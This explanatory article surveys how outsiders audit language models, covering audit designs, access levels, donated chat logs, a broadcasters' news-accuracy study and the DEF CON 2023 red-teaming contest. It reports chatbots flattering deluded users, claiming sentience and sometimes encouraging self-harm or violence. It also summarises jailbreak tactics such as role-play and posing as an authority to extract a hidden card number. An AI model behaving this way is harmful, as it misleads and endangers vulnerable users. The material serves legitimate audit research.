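# External audits of large language models: what code, non-invasive, crowd-sourced, agent and scraping audits can show

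## What an external audit of a language model is

An external audit of a language model is a structured examination of the model, or a product that contains it, by people outside the organisation that built it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Auditors ask, for example, whether a chatbot gives wrong answers about an election, treats people differently by race, or leaks personal details from the text it learned from. The company whose system they examine is called the auditee. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing broadly, as a process in which an independent auditor gathers evidence about what a system or an organisation does, evaluates it, and reports the result to the people it concerns.

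The word suggests accountants. Much of the method, though, comes from a kind of field experiment that social scientists use to catch discrimination.

### From résumés to platforms

In the 1970s, economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination by landlords. The best-known version today concerns jobs. Researchers write résumés with equal education and experience, put the name "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and send them to real employers, choosing at random which employer gets which name. If the résumés with the name "Emily" get more replies, the name caused the difference, because nothing else differed systematically. Researchers also hire testers to ask for a mortgage or try to buy a car in person. Those results are harder to interpret, since any two testers differ in more than race.

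Audit studies break some ordinary rules of research ethics. The employers do not know about the experiment, have not consented to it, and spend time on applicants who do not exist. Researchers have mostly accepted this because the question matters so much and the result is a simple percentage that a judge can understand.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms such as Google and YouTube. Its opening case is SABRE, a computer system owned by American Airlines through which travel agents booked flights on many airlines. American arranged for SABRE to list American's own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive. In 1984 the US regulator ordered the operators of such systems to give their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. No comparable rule covered internet platforms in 2014, so researchers would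 have to investigate for themselves.

The housing studies tested many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, not to investigate any particular one. An audit of Google's search engine, by contrast, examines one company, which makes it closer to investigative reporting than to a survey. Sandvig and colleagues expected organised corporate opposition to such audits, especially from companies that had done wrong.

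They described five designs:

- In a code audit, the auditor reads the system's source code, configuration and written instructions.
- In a non-invasive audit, the auditor studies what users report or share about their ordinary use, and sends nothing to the system.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends many queries and records the answers, without posing as particular users.
- In an agent audit, automated accounts pose as users. Sandvig and colleagues, like most of the older literature, call this a sock-puppet audit. The "agent" is the fake user, and a very simple script can play the part.
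- In a crowd-sourced audit, many recruited people use the system on the auditor's instructions and return the results.

This classification sorts audits by who interacts with the system and what the auditor gets back. It does not depend on what the system does, so a scheme for search engines and video recommendations also fits chatbots. Only some of the designs are still matched-pair experiments, as older audits were, and code audits are not among them. An agent audit can be a résumé study with software in place of the résumés, and a crowd-sourced audit can be the same study with people.

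Other reviews classify audits slightly differently. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, leaves the non-invasive design out of its list and adds the "carrier puppet", a fake user whose actions affect real users. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) separates scraping a web page from querying an API, an interface through which programs send queries. It also classifies a study as crowd-sourced if volunteers install a browser extension that records what they see. By the definitions above, such a study is non-invasive unless the auditor tells the volunteers what to do.

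Auditors have used some designs far more than others. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a systematic review of platform audits, counted 87 papers with non-personalised scraping, 48 with personalised scraping, and one with a code audit. The reviewers suspected that they had missed many tests of generative AI because researchers often do not call such tests audits. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the vast majority of empirical work still infers how an algorithm behaves from its outputs.

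### The parts of a language model product

A chatbot's outputs depend on more than the model. A model learns from text, called its training data, and training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Some companies stop there and publish the weights. A chatbot product adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user writes anything), filters that block or change some inputs and outputs, search tools that fetch documents for the model to draw on, an interface that presents the answer, and often a memory of the user's earlier conversations and preferences.

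These parts can belong to different organisations. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot as an example. One company supplies the model, another hosts it, a developer adds safety filters and knowledge about the business, and the customer's use personalises the result. Each of them typically sees only the part it manages.

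The parts also affect each other. *Caught in the Cascade*, an earlier paper by Neumann and Singh, describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot to which a user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The memory adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Those messages trigger the counselling guidelines for workplace problems, and the safety filter then escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model alone would show that it can recognise distress, and testing the finished product would show the escalation, but neither test would show how the user's passing remark led to it.

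That example is hypothetical, but Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they put identical test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat window and the API, where most of the product's extra parts are absent. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap varied a great deal. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the chat window. The researchers tried to close the gap by adding publicly circulated copies of the products' system prompts to the API and, separately, by varying the settings that control how a model samples and reasons. Neither step reliably made the API behave like the product.

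Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the chat window and the API used the same weights, so some of the gap may come from a different version of the model and not from the layers around it. In either case, an auditor's API results describe only the API, and they may soon be out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), another comparison of API and chat results, warns that companies make many updates silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same.

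### Levels of access

An auditor's access determines how much of this they can examine. The usual terms for access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect and modify the model itself by reading its weights, observing its internal activity while it works on a question, and training it further to see what changes. Casper and colleagues also define an intermediate arrangement, "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors may run any test on the model but cannot copy its weights.

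The paper adds a category called outside-the-box access, which covers material about the system, including source code, training data, documentation, internal test results and details of how the company deploys the product. It argues that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

| Type of audit | Access | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive | None directly; users pass on what they saw | Answers from ordinary use |
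| Crowd-sourced | Black-box | Answers to recruited people |
| Scraping | Black-box, or grey-box if an API also returns probabilities | Answers to a program's queries |
| Agent | Black-box | Answers to simulated users |
| Code | Outside-the-box | Source code, configuration, written instructions |
| Tests of model internals | White-box | Weights and internal activity |

Most of what determines a language model's answer is in its weights, and an auditor can have all the surrounding code without having the weights. The row for code audits may therefore differ from what a programmer expects, since programmers use "white-box" to mean access to the source code. The last row has no counterpart among the 2014 designs, which Sandvig and colleagues developed for platforms rather than for models whose internals an auditor might inspect.

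### The company, the model and the application

Every design in the table can produce a one-off result that applies to one system, one set of questions and one month. A full-process audit is a programme that covers data, training, release, everyday use and incidents. Mökander and colleagues offer the clearest plan for one, with audits at three layers.

The governance audit examines the company. Auditors review how it manages quality and risk, assemble a chronological record of how it developed the model (including the model's purpose, the data used and the tests run), and establish who is responsible for what. They need documents, staff interviews and training data. Mökander and colleagues, following an older scheme, call this access "white-box" too; Casper and colleagues would class much of it as "outside-the-box".

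The model audit takes place after initial training and before release. It tests the model apart from any particular use, and Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least four properties: performance on a range of tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security (how hard it is to extract training data from the model), and truthfulness. Auditors should also examine the training data, and they need the same direct access to the model as its developer.

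The application audit examines a product that uses the model, such as a medical chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and within the uses the model's developer intended, and then how its outputs affect different groups of users. Black-box access is often enough. Auditing at this layer also has to continue after release, because a single test cannot catch harms that appear only as people use the product.

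The layers depend on one another. A model audit produces a list of the model's limitations, and the application audit checks whether the product's makers took them into account. Logs from the application show what went wrong in use, and the developer should revise the model accordingly. The governance audit checks that the company has a procedure for this. If the audits weren't connected in this way, a company could pass all three without learning from its incidents.

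Mökander and colleagues described a blueprint and left open who would carry it out. If Neumann and Singh are right, the blueprint also has a gap, because prompts, filters and memory lie between the model and the finished application, and auditors who test only the model and the application will miss what happens between them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They recommend periodic in-depth audits of what changes slowly, such as a company's safety culture, additional audits after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automatic monitoring of what changes quickly. They also want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, also want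 auditing to continue throughout a system's life because, they argue, many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment.

### Who audits, and on what terms

An internal audit is done by a unit within the company, usually one that reports to the board. The auditors start with access to engineers, design documents and risk assessments, and established frameworks for internal audits assume this cooperation. But their independence is limited, because managers can pressure them or ignore a recommendation that would cost money. External auditors generally have more independence but less access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box, regulators something between grey-box and white-box, and outside researchers, civil society groups and users black-box.

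External audits divide again by the auditor's relation to the company. In an adversarial audit, the auditor works without privileged access and mainly aims to expose harm. In a cooperative audit, the company opens its doors, and the aim is to give assurance and help fix what the auditor finds. (Mökander and colleagues say "collaborative".)

The two founding papers disagree about whether an audit needs the company's cooperation. Sandvig and colleagues thought audits of platforms were inherently oppositional. They did not list a design in which researchers question the company, since a guilty company would be unlikely to disclose what it had done. Mökander and colleagues hold that audits of language models need active collaboration to work. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two papers sought different evidence. Sandvig and colleagues wanted evidence that a platform might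 hide, which an outsider can often get by choosing the right queries to run on the platform. Mökander and colleagues wanted to examine training data and internal procedures, which outsiders cannot obtain for most commercial models by querying a chatbot, however many questions they ask.

Auditors usually need the audited company's consent to get deep access, unless the company publishes its code or weights or a law compels disclosure. Brundage and colleagues describe a practice in which most outside assessments otherwise rely on public information and public products, and developers who grant more access do so through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

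Deep access also exposes secrets, some of which a company has good reason to keep. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and training data may contain personal information. Keeping some details secret also protects the public. Sandvig and colleagues mention Reddit, a discussion site that published most of its code but kept one part of its voting system closed because spammers would have used it to manipulate the rankings. They also discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale to disclose algorithms to a trusted third party instead of to everyone. When a company refuses access on grounds of secrecy, it can therefore be hard for outsiders to tell whether its reason is good.

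## Non-invasive audits: what users' own chat records show

If a company refuses an auditor access, the auditor can still get data from the company's users. OpenAI lets any ChatGPT user download a full copy of their conversations, and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to the personal data a company holds about them. Users can share these records with researchers for a non-invasive audit. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues discussed this method mostly as a kind of survey and wondered whether "audit" was the right word for it. Donated chat histories have since made it far more informative.

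### How a donation works

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) describe each stage of a large donation of chat records in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 202,590 conversations in all.

1. The researchers advertised a paid task on Clickworker, a website where people do small jobs online. The advertisement explained that they wanted complete histories, would never publish the raw conversations, and would let participants withdraw. Participants gave consent on the study's website and confirmed that the account was their own.
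2. Each participant requested an export from OpenAI and received an archive of every conversation, with details such as which model had answered.
3. Before the upload, a script in the participant's own browser deleted names, email addresses and other direct identifiers.
4. The researchers used language models to code the conversations, which means giving each one labels such as its topic or purpose. One of them then labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the model's labels. The two agreed 88% of the time on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. They agreed much less on self-expression: the human confirmed only about a third of the conversations that the model had put in that category.

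The script in the third step cannot remove every identifying detail. People write about their workplaces, illnesses and relatives, and a few such details together can identify someone. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore published the labels but withheld the text, though academics can apply to see part of it. Anyone can recalculate their percentages, but few people can check whether a label fits its conversation. Labelling the conversations also exposes them to an AI company, because the researchers send them to its model. In this case, the companies' terms ruled out training on them.

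Anonymity can also conflict with the right to withdraw. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories, and warned donors beforehand that their histories could not be deleted later on request.

An earlier method was to record conversations as they happened. For WildChat, a public collection from 2024, researchers gave people free access to a chatbot if they agreed to have their conversations recorded and shared. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version of WildChat with the histories of 300 paid donors. Nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.64 million users had only one conversation, while the donors averaged 461 each over about two years. WildChat's users also knew while typing that strangers would read their words, so they may have held back, whereas donors had most of their conversations before anyone asked for them.

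### Nineteen people, 391,562 messages

Some people who talk to a chatbot for weeks or months come to believe they have invented faster-than-light travel, or that the chatbot is conscious and its maker is tormenting it. Researchers call it a delusional spiral when a user's false beliefs grow over a long exchange, often with the chatbot's encouragement. Until recently, outsiders knew about these episodes mostly from newspapers and lawsuits.

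For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the conversations themselves. They ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred some participants. The team excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no sign of delusions. That left 4,761 conversations from 19 people. One person's log makes up almost a third of the messages. Another participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

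The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, and cut these to 28. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. A code usually counted as present if it scored at least 7, but the threshold was 9 for the codes about suicide and violence and a few others.

To check the model, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, with three people coding each message. The model matched the human majority 78% of the time. Its score on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.57. Agreement among the humans was 0.61 on a similar measure, so the task is hard for people too. Most of the model's mistakes were applying a code when the human majority did not. It applied a code 299 times, and the humans confirmed 183 of those.

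More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered the user or affirmed the user's ideas (the figure in the paper's introduction is "more than 80%"). In 37.5% of messages the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. About 15.5% of the users' own messages showed delusional thinking. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages.

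The most alarming figures are the least certain. Two researchers read every user message that the model had coded as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. After the violent messages, the chatbot encouraged the user 33.3% of the time according to one part of the paper and 17% according to another, so it is hard to put much weight on either figure.

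The human check confirmed only three of the ten messages that the model had coded as assisting violence, and three of ten for self-harm. Only two of the 19 participants had sent five or more violent messages.

Even so, one genuine log is enough to show that a chatbot can behave in a given way, and the logs contain things that a tester would be unlikely to think of trying. One participant who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a character and fell in love with that character. Others devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next. The longest conversation ran to 5,067 messages.

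A second study, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), used a language model to rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers in the 15,555 health conversations from the researchers' four-country collection. Each conversation got the score of its worst answer, and roughly one in five were rated high-risk. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers could also give the rating model a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. With this profile, the model rated about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe as high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points, because heavy lifting is fine for most adults but dangerous for some people who have had surgery. A tester with a new account has no such history and could miss these risks. However, the ratings are a model's judgement, and the researchers do not know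 whether anyone came to harm.

### Who donates

Neither study can show how common a harm is among chatbot users in general. An example with invented numbers shows how far off an estimate could be.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and has seriously harmed 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. Researchers ask people with bad experiences to donate their chat histories. One in ten of the harmed users donates, which gives 100 histories, and one in a thousand of the other 999,000 users donates, which gives 999. Of these 1,099 histories, 100, or 9.1%, contain the harm. Even though every log is genuine and every label is correct, the apparent rate is 91 times the true one.

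In general, if a share $p$ of users suffered the harm, and harmed users are $r$ times as likely to donate as others, the share of donors who suffered it is $pr/(pr + 1 - p)$. Here $r$ is 100. Recruiting ten times as many donors in the same way would not change the 9.1%. The researchers cannot calculate $r$ from the donated logs, because it also depends on the users who did not donate.

Moore and colleagues removed the logs without delusions, so the rate of delusion in their sample is 100% by design. They wanted to describe such cases, and they say that the sample is not representative. Recruitment can also leave out people with delusions, because someone who still believes that the chatbot is a captive mind is unlikely to answer an advertisement about harmful chatbots.

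Paying a broader group of people to donate their chat records reduces the bias toward donors who were harmed, but it introduces other biases. The four-country donors all do paid work online, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations. Sandvig and colleagues thought this design would need a weighted, representative sample, which would be very expensive. Weighting can correct for too many young men, but not for people's reluctance to share the conversations that went worst.

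Comparisons within the same conversations are more reliable. The health study rated each conversation with and without the user's history, so differences between users cannot explain a difference between the two ratings. The size of that difference for other users is unknown.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Declarations of love may keep people talking, or people who are already attached to a chatbot may both write love messages and stay longer. The logs fit both explanations because nobody assigned the messages at random, as an auditor can with simulated users.

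The harm may even have come before the chatbot use. A person who is becoming delusional may start writing to a chatbot all night because it always answers. Television and radio have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. The researchers had no diagnoses for the participants, and a chat log doesn't show what happened in the weeks before its first message.

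Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied the order of messages in the logs of the same 19 people, because an experiment that exposed people to a chatbot that feeds delusions would be unethical. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades. After $t$ turns its strength is $\beta e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\beta$ is the initial strength and $\lambda$ the speed of fading. They estimated $\beta$ and $\lambda$ separately for the user's influence on the chatbot and the chatbot's influence on the user.

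The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first (5.68 against 1.25 in log-odds) but halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user took 0.81 of a turn to halve and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages also made its later ones more likely, and this effect lasted longest. The statistical model fitted the logs significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

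This is evidence that the chatbot did not merely echo its user. It does not prove causation, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, because something outside the log, such as a sleepless week, could have affected the user's messages throughout. The sample also does not include people who received the same flattery and were unaffected by it.

### Asking users instead

Surveying users is cheaper than collecting donated chat records and intrudes less on their privacy. But Sandvig and colleagues warned that memory is unreliable and that people distort their answers. They cite surveys in which up to half of the answers about behaviour were wrong when checked against measurements. A well-known example is that many non-voters say they voted.

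Karnam and colleagues had survey answers and chat logs from the same 300 people. In the survey, 71% said they used ChatGPT for learning and education, and 45% for medical advice. In the logs, health was the most common topic. These results don't contradict each other, because the survey measured how many people used ChatGPT for each purpose, not how many conversations they had about it. But an auditor with only the survey would have ranked health much lower.

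People have donated conversations about their illnesses and suicidal thoughts, although Sandvig and colleagues had also expected privacy concerns to keep this design from covering health and other sensitive subjects. Nobody can tell, however, what the people who declined would have shared.

Interviews can add information missing from chat logs. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had been through such episodes, including many of the 19. According to Moore and colleagues, their accounts matched the logs.

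### Whether a log is genuine

Users can edit their own chat logs. Ten of the 19 participants supplied a ChatGPT data export, which includes times and model names. Most of the others sent PDF or Word documents, which contain less information that can be used to check a log's authenticity. Journalists had already investigated the events described in some participants' logs, which provided outside confirmation.

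Cryptography can make later changes to a log detectable. Ortiz-Gárces, Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale conversational data auditability via cryptographic commitments and hash-chained audit-ledger verification*, tested a method on nearly four million records from public collections, including WildChat. The method computes a short fingerprint of each record, which changes if even one character of the record changes. It groups the fingerprints into blocks, and each block includes the fingerprint of the previous block, so altering any record breaks the chain. The method detected every kind of tampering the researchers tried. It works only if someone keeps a trusted copy of the earlier fingerprints, because a forger who controls all the files could rebuild the whole chain. It also cannot detect edits a donor made before the log was first fingerprinted. To find those, an auditor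 would need the company to compare the log with its own copy.

A genuine log can also be incomplete. Users can delete conversations before exporting the rest. When a user asks ChatGPT to try again, the export keeps both answers as separate branches, and Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch to analyse. They also left out messages that ChatGPT hides from the user, such as system instructions, which can influence the visible reply.

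## Crowd-sourced audits: journalists and volunteers test chatbots

In a crowd-sourced audit, the auditor can have all the recruits put the same questions to several chatbots and then compare the answers. Donated chat logs are harder to compare because hardly any two donors asked the same thing. The auditor can also set only a goal, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret, and let the recruits choose the method. They may then find faults that nobody thought to write a question about. In 2025 a group of public broadcasters gave journalists a fixed list of questions, while in 2023 the organisers of a contest for hackers gave visitors a list of goals.

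### Thirty questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

1. The organisers collected questions that their audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They kept the 30 on which the most broadcasters had published something, and ignored how hard the questions were.
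2. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, staff at each broadcaster put every question to the free version of each assistant, in a new chat each time. They began with a request to use their own broadcaster's sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for this period.
3. Journalists at the broadcasters, 271 in all, graded the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked at accuracy (including the accuracy of quotations), at whether the cited sources supported the claims, and at whether the answer kept opinion apart from fact. They also checked for opinions that a reader might wrongly attribute to the broadcaster, and for missing context. On each point an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.
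4. A team at each broadcaster checked every "significant" rating, and the central team checked the data again.

Finland's Yle worked in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers, or 2,760 answers in total (23 sets × 4 chatbots × 30 questions). The journalists graded 2,709 of these. The rest were refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to grade. Some broadcasters also asked their own questions, which added 353 answers.

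Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least a minor one. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

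The accuracy column leaves out misquotations. With those included, all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%.

Gemini looks by far the worst, but almost entirely because of its sourcing. It had the lowest share of answers with serious factual errors. An answer with no direct link to any source counted as having a significant sourcing issue, so a correct answer without a link would count toward the 45% just as a serious factual error does. For example, Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

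Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources probably affected the results too. When staff at CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked Gemini about the Los Angeles fires, its answer credited CBC with several claims and linked to five pages, none of them CBC's. A user who had asked only about the fires might not have seen these false attributions. The request made sense for the broadcasters, who wanted to know how assistants treat their journalism, but it makes the 45% a worse estimate of what an ordinary user sees.

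The choice of questions also affects the total. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The organisers had to settle the questions well in advance, which kept out most breaking news, a subject assistants handle badly. The 45% total may therefore understate the problem for someone following a story hour by hour.

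### Has anything changed since?

The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four assistants six months earlier. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. This is encouraging, but the rounds used different news stories and different numbers of answers (362 in one and 237 in the other). The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second.

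When the EBU published the international results, it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). It does not seem to have published another round since. At an event alongside a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU called for stricter rules on AI-generated news. Advanced Television's report on the event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gives the 2025 figures. The chatbots have changed since they were tested. For example, ChatGPT's default model had already gone from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the study appeared. The share of people who use chatbots for news also rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to surveys by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre.

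None of the four developers seems to have responded publicly to the findings. Reuters asked them for comment, but its story, as The Express Tribune (2025) carried it, contains only older and more general statements. Google had said that it welcomes feedback on Gemini. OpenAI and Microsoft had said that they were working on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Perplexity advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its research modes. Deutsche Welle's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) quoted OpenAI's statement about the earlier BBC study. OpenAI spoke of helping users discover good journalism and did not mention the error rate.

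### Agreement between graders

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another; DW reported 53%. The EBU and BBC note that assistants may perform worse in some languages, that they may find less to draw on from some broadcasters' websites, and that some journalists may grade more strictly. They warn against ranking countries or languages because each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions.

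Auditors usually measure strictness by having two people grade the same answers. Suppose that Anna and Ben both grade 100 answers. Both find a significant issue in 30, only Anna finds one in 15, only Ben finds one in 10, and neither finds one in the remaining 45. They agree on 75 answers out of 100. That sounds good, but they would agree on many answers by luck. Anna flags 45% of answers and Ben flags 40%. If each flagged answers at random at those rates, they would agree on a share of

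$$0.45 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.60 = 0.51.$$

Cohen's kappa, the measure that Moore and colleagues used for their chat logs, is the share of the remaining distance that the graders actually covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49.$$

Raw agreement misleads most when a fault is rare. If Anna and Ben each flag five answers in 100 for adding an opinion, but have only one flagged answer in common, they still agree on 92 of the 100. Kappa is then 0.16, barely better than chance. In the broadcasters' study, 6% of the answers that used a broadcaster's content had this fault.

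The EBU and BBC gave the journalists written and video briefings, with examples showing when to rate a problem "some" and when to rate it "significant". They did not report whether any answers were graded twice or how often graders agreed. The teams who checked the ratings concentrated on those already marked "significant", so they could correct a harsh grader more easily than a lenient one. Four of the broadcasters worked in English and could have graded a sample of each other's answers, which would have shown how much of the difference between their results came from the graders.

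A high kappa would not rule out bias, because graders who agree with each other can share the same bias. The broadcasters had an interest in the result. They say that assistants may be drawing readers away from publishers, and they were pressing regulators to act. The journalists did not know which assistant they were grading, so a general suspicion of AI should not have affected the ranking of the four much, but it could have raised all four figures.

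### Fifty minutes with a hacker

DEF CON is an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas. In August 2023, Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and the convention's AI Village held a public red-teaming event there. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI built the models tested, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire).

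Participants had 50 minutes and a list of 21 challenges, as *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported. One was to extract a credit card number hidden in the model's instructions or data. Others were to make the model get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range, describe a US law that does not exist, or say that some group of people is worth less than others.

Participants submitted conversations in which they thought an attack had worked, and a grader accepted or rejected each one. The rules set a standard of proof for some challenges. Participants had to be able to show from Wikipedia that a claim about a political event was false, and a contradiction had to be obvious to an independent third party. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the data the organisers released after the event, does not include the graders' identities or how often they agreed.

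Over two and a half days, 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 of them. Graders accepted 2,702, or 42% of the submissions, although the organisers report 45.39%. The success rate was 76% for bad maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

The organisers' later analysis focuses more on methods than numbers. Its summary, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), reports that the best attacks looked much like ordinary use. People asked the model to play a role or write a story, or spoke as if they were an authority on the subject and the model's answers agreed with them. The analysis did not compare the companies. The dataset did not label the developers, some of whom had supplied research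 models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with additional filters.

### A failure rate and a list of failures

The 76% for maths at DEF CON and the broadcasters' 45% do not show that chatbots are worse at maths than at news, because the percentages have different denominators. The broadcasters divided the number of bad answers by the total number of answers. The DEF CON figure is a share of submissions, and participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded. It mostly measures how well participants recognised wrong sums. The overall DEF CON success rate was 42% of submissions but about 15% of all conversations.

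Even 15% says little about ordinary use, because the participants kept trying until something broke. If a model gets a fraction $e$ of questions wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ questions is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n.$$

If a chatbot has an error rate of 2%, someone who asks it 50 questions has a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. When thousands of people ask questions, even a very reliable model will produce a long list of failures, and the length of the list depends on how hard the crowd tried.

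Lists of failures are still useful. One confirmed conversation in which a model reveals a hidden card number proves that the failure is possible and lets the developer study how it happened. An auditor with a fixed set of questions can easily miss such a failure. But a regulator deciding whether a chatbot is good enough for a public information service needs to know how often it fails on questions like those the public will ask. The broadcasters got some evidence of both specific failures and their frequency, because the graders also wrote comments. In a companion toolkit, the EBU and BBC catalogue the types of error, including an over-confident tone.

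The broadcasters' audit was less suited to finding causes. The EBU and BBC point out that ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada described Trump's trade war as aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT described it as aimed mainly at the European Union. They present this as different facts for different users, but the two answers came from different assistants, in different languages, after requests for different sources. A matched pair, like the résumés with the names Emily and Lakisha, would have differed in only one of these ways.

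### What prizes and time limits do

Participants at DEF CON had 50 minutes for 21 challenges, or less than two and a half minutes each. Their conversations averaged 9.4 messages, including the chatbot's replies. The delusional spirals in the donated chat logs took far longer to develop, so nobody could have found one at this event.

The contest also influenced which faults people looked for. The three participants with the most points each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Participants had 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and 1,668 about bad maths, but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights and 191 about whether a model treats majority and minority groups inconsistently. Participants could tell immediately when a model had revealed the card number. Showing that a model treats two groups differently takes at least two comparable questions and some thought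 about what makes a comparison fair, so it is a slow way to earn points in a timed contest. The small number of conversations about discrimination is therefore not evidence that the models rarely discriminated.

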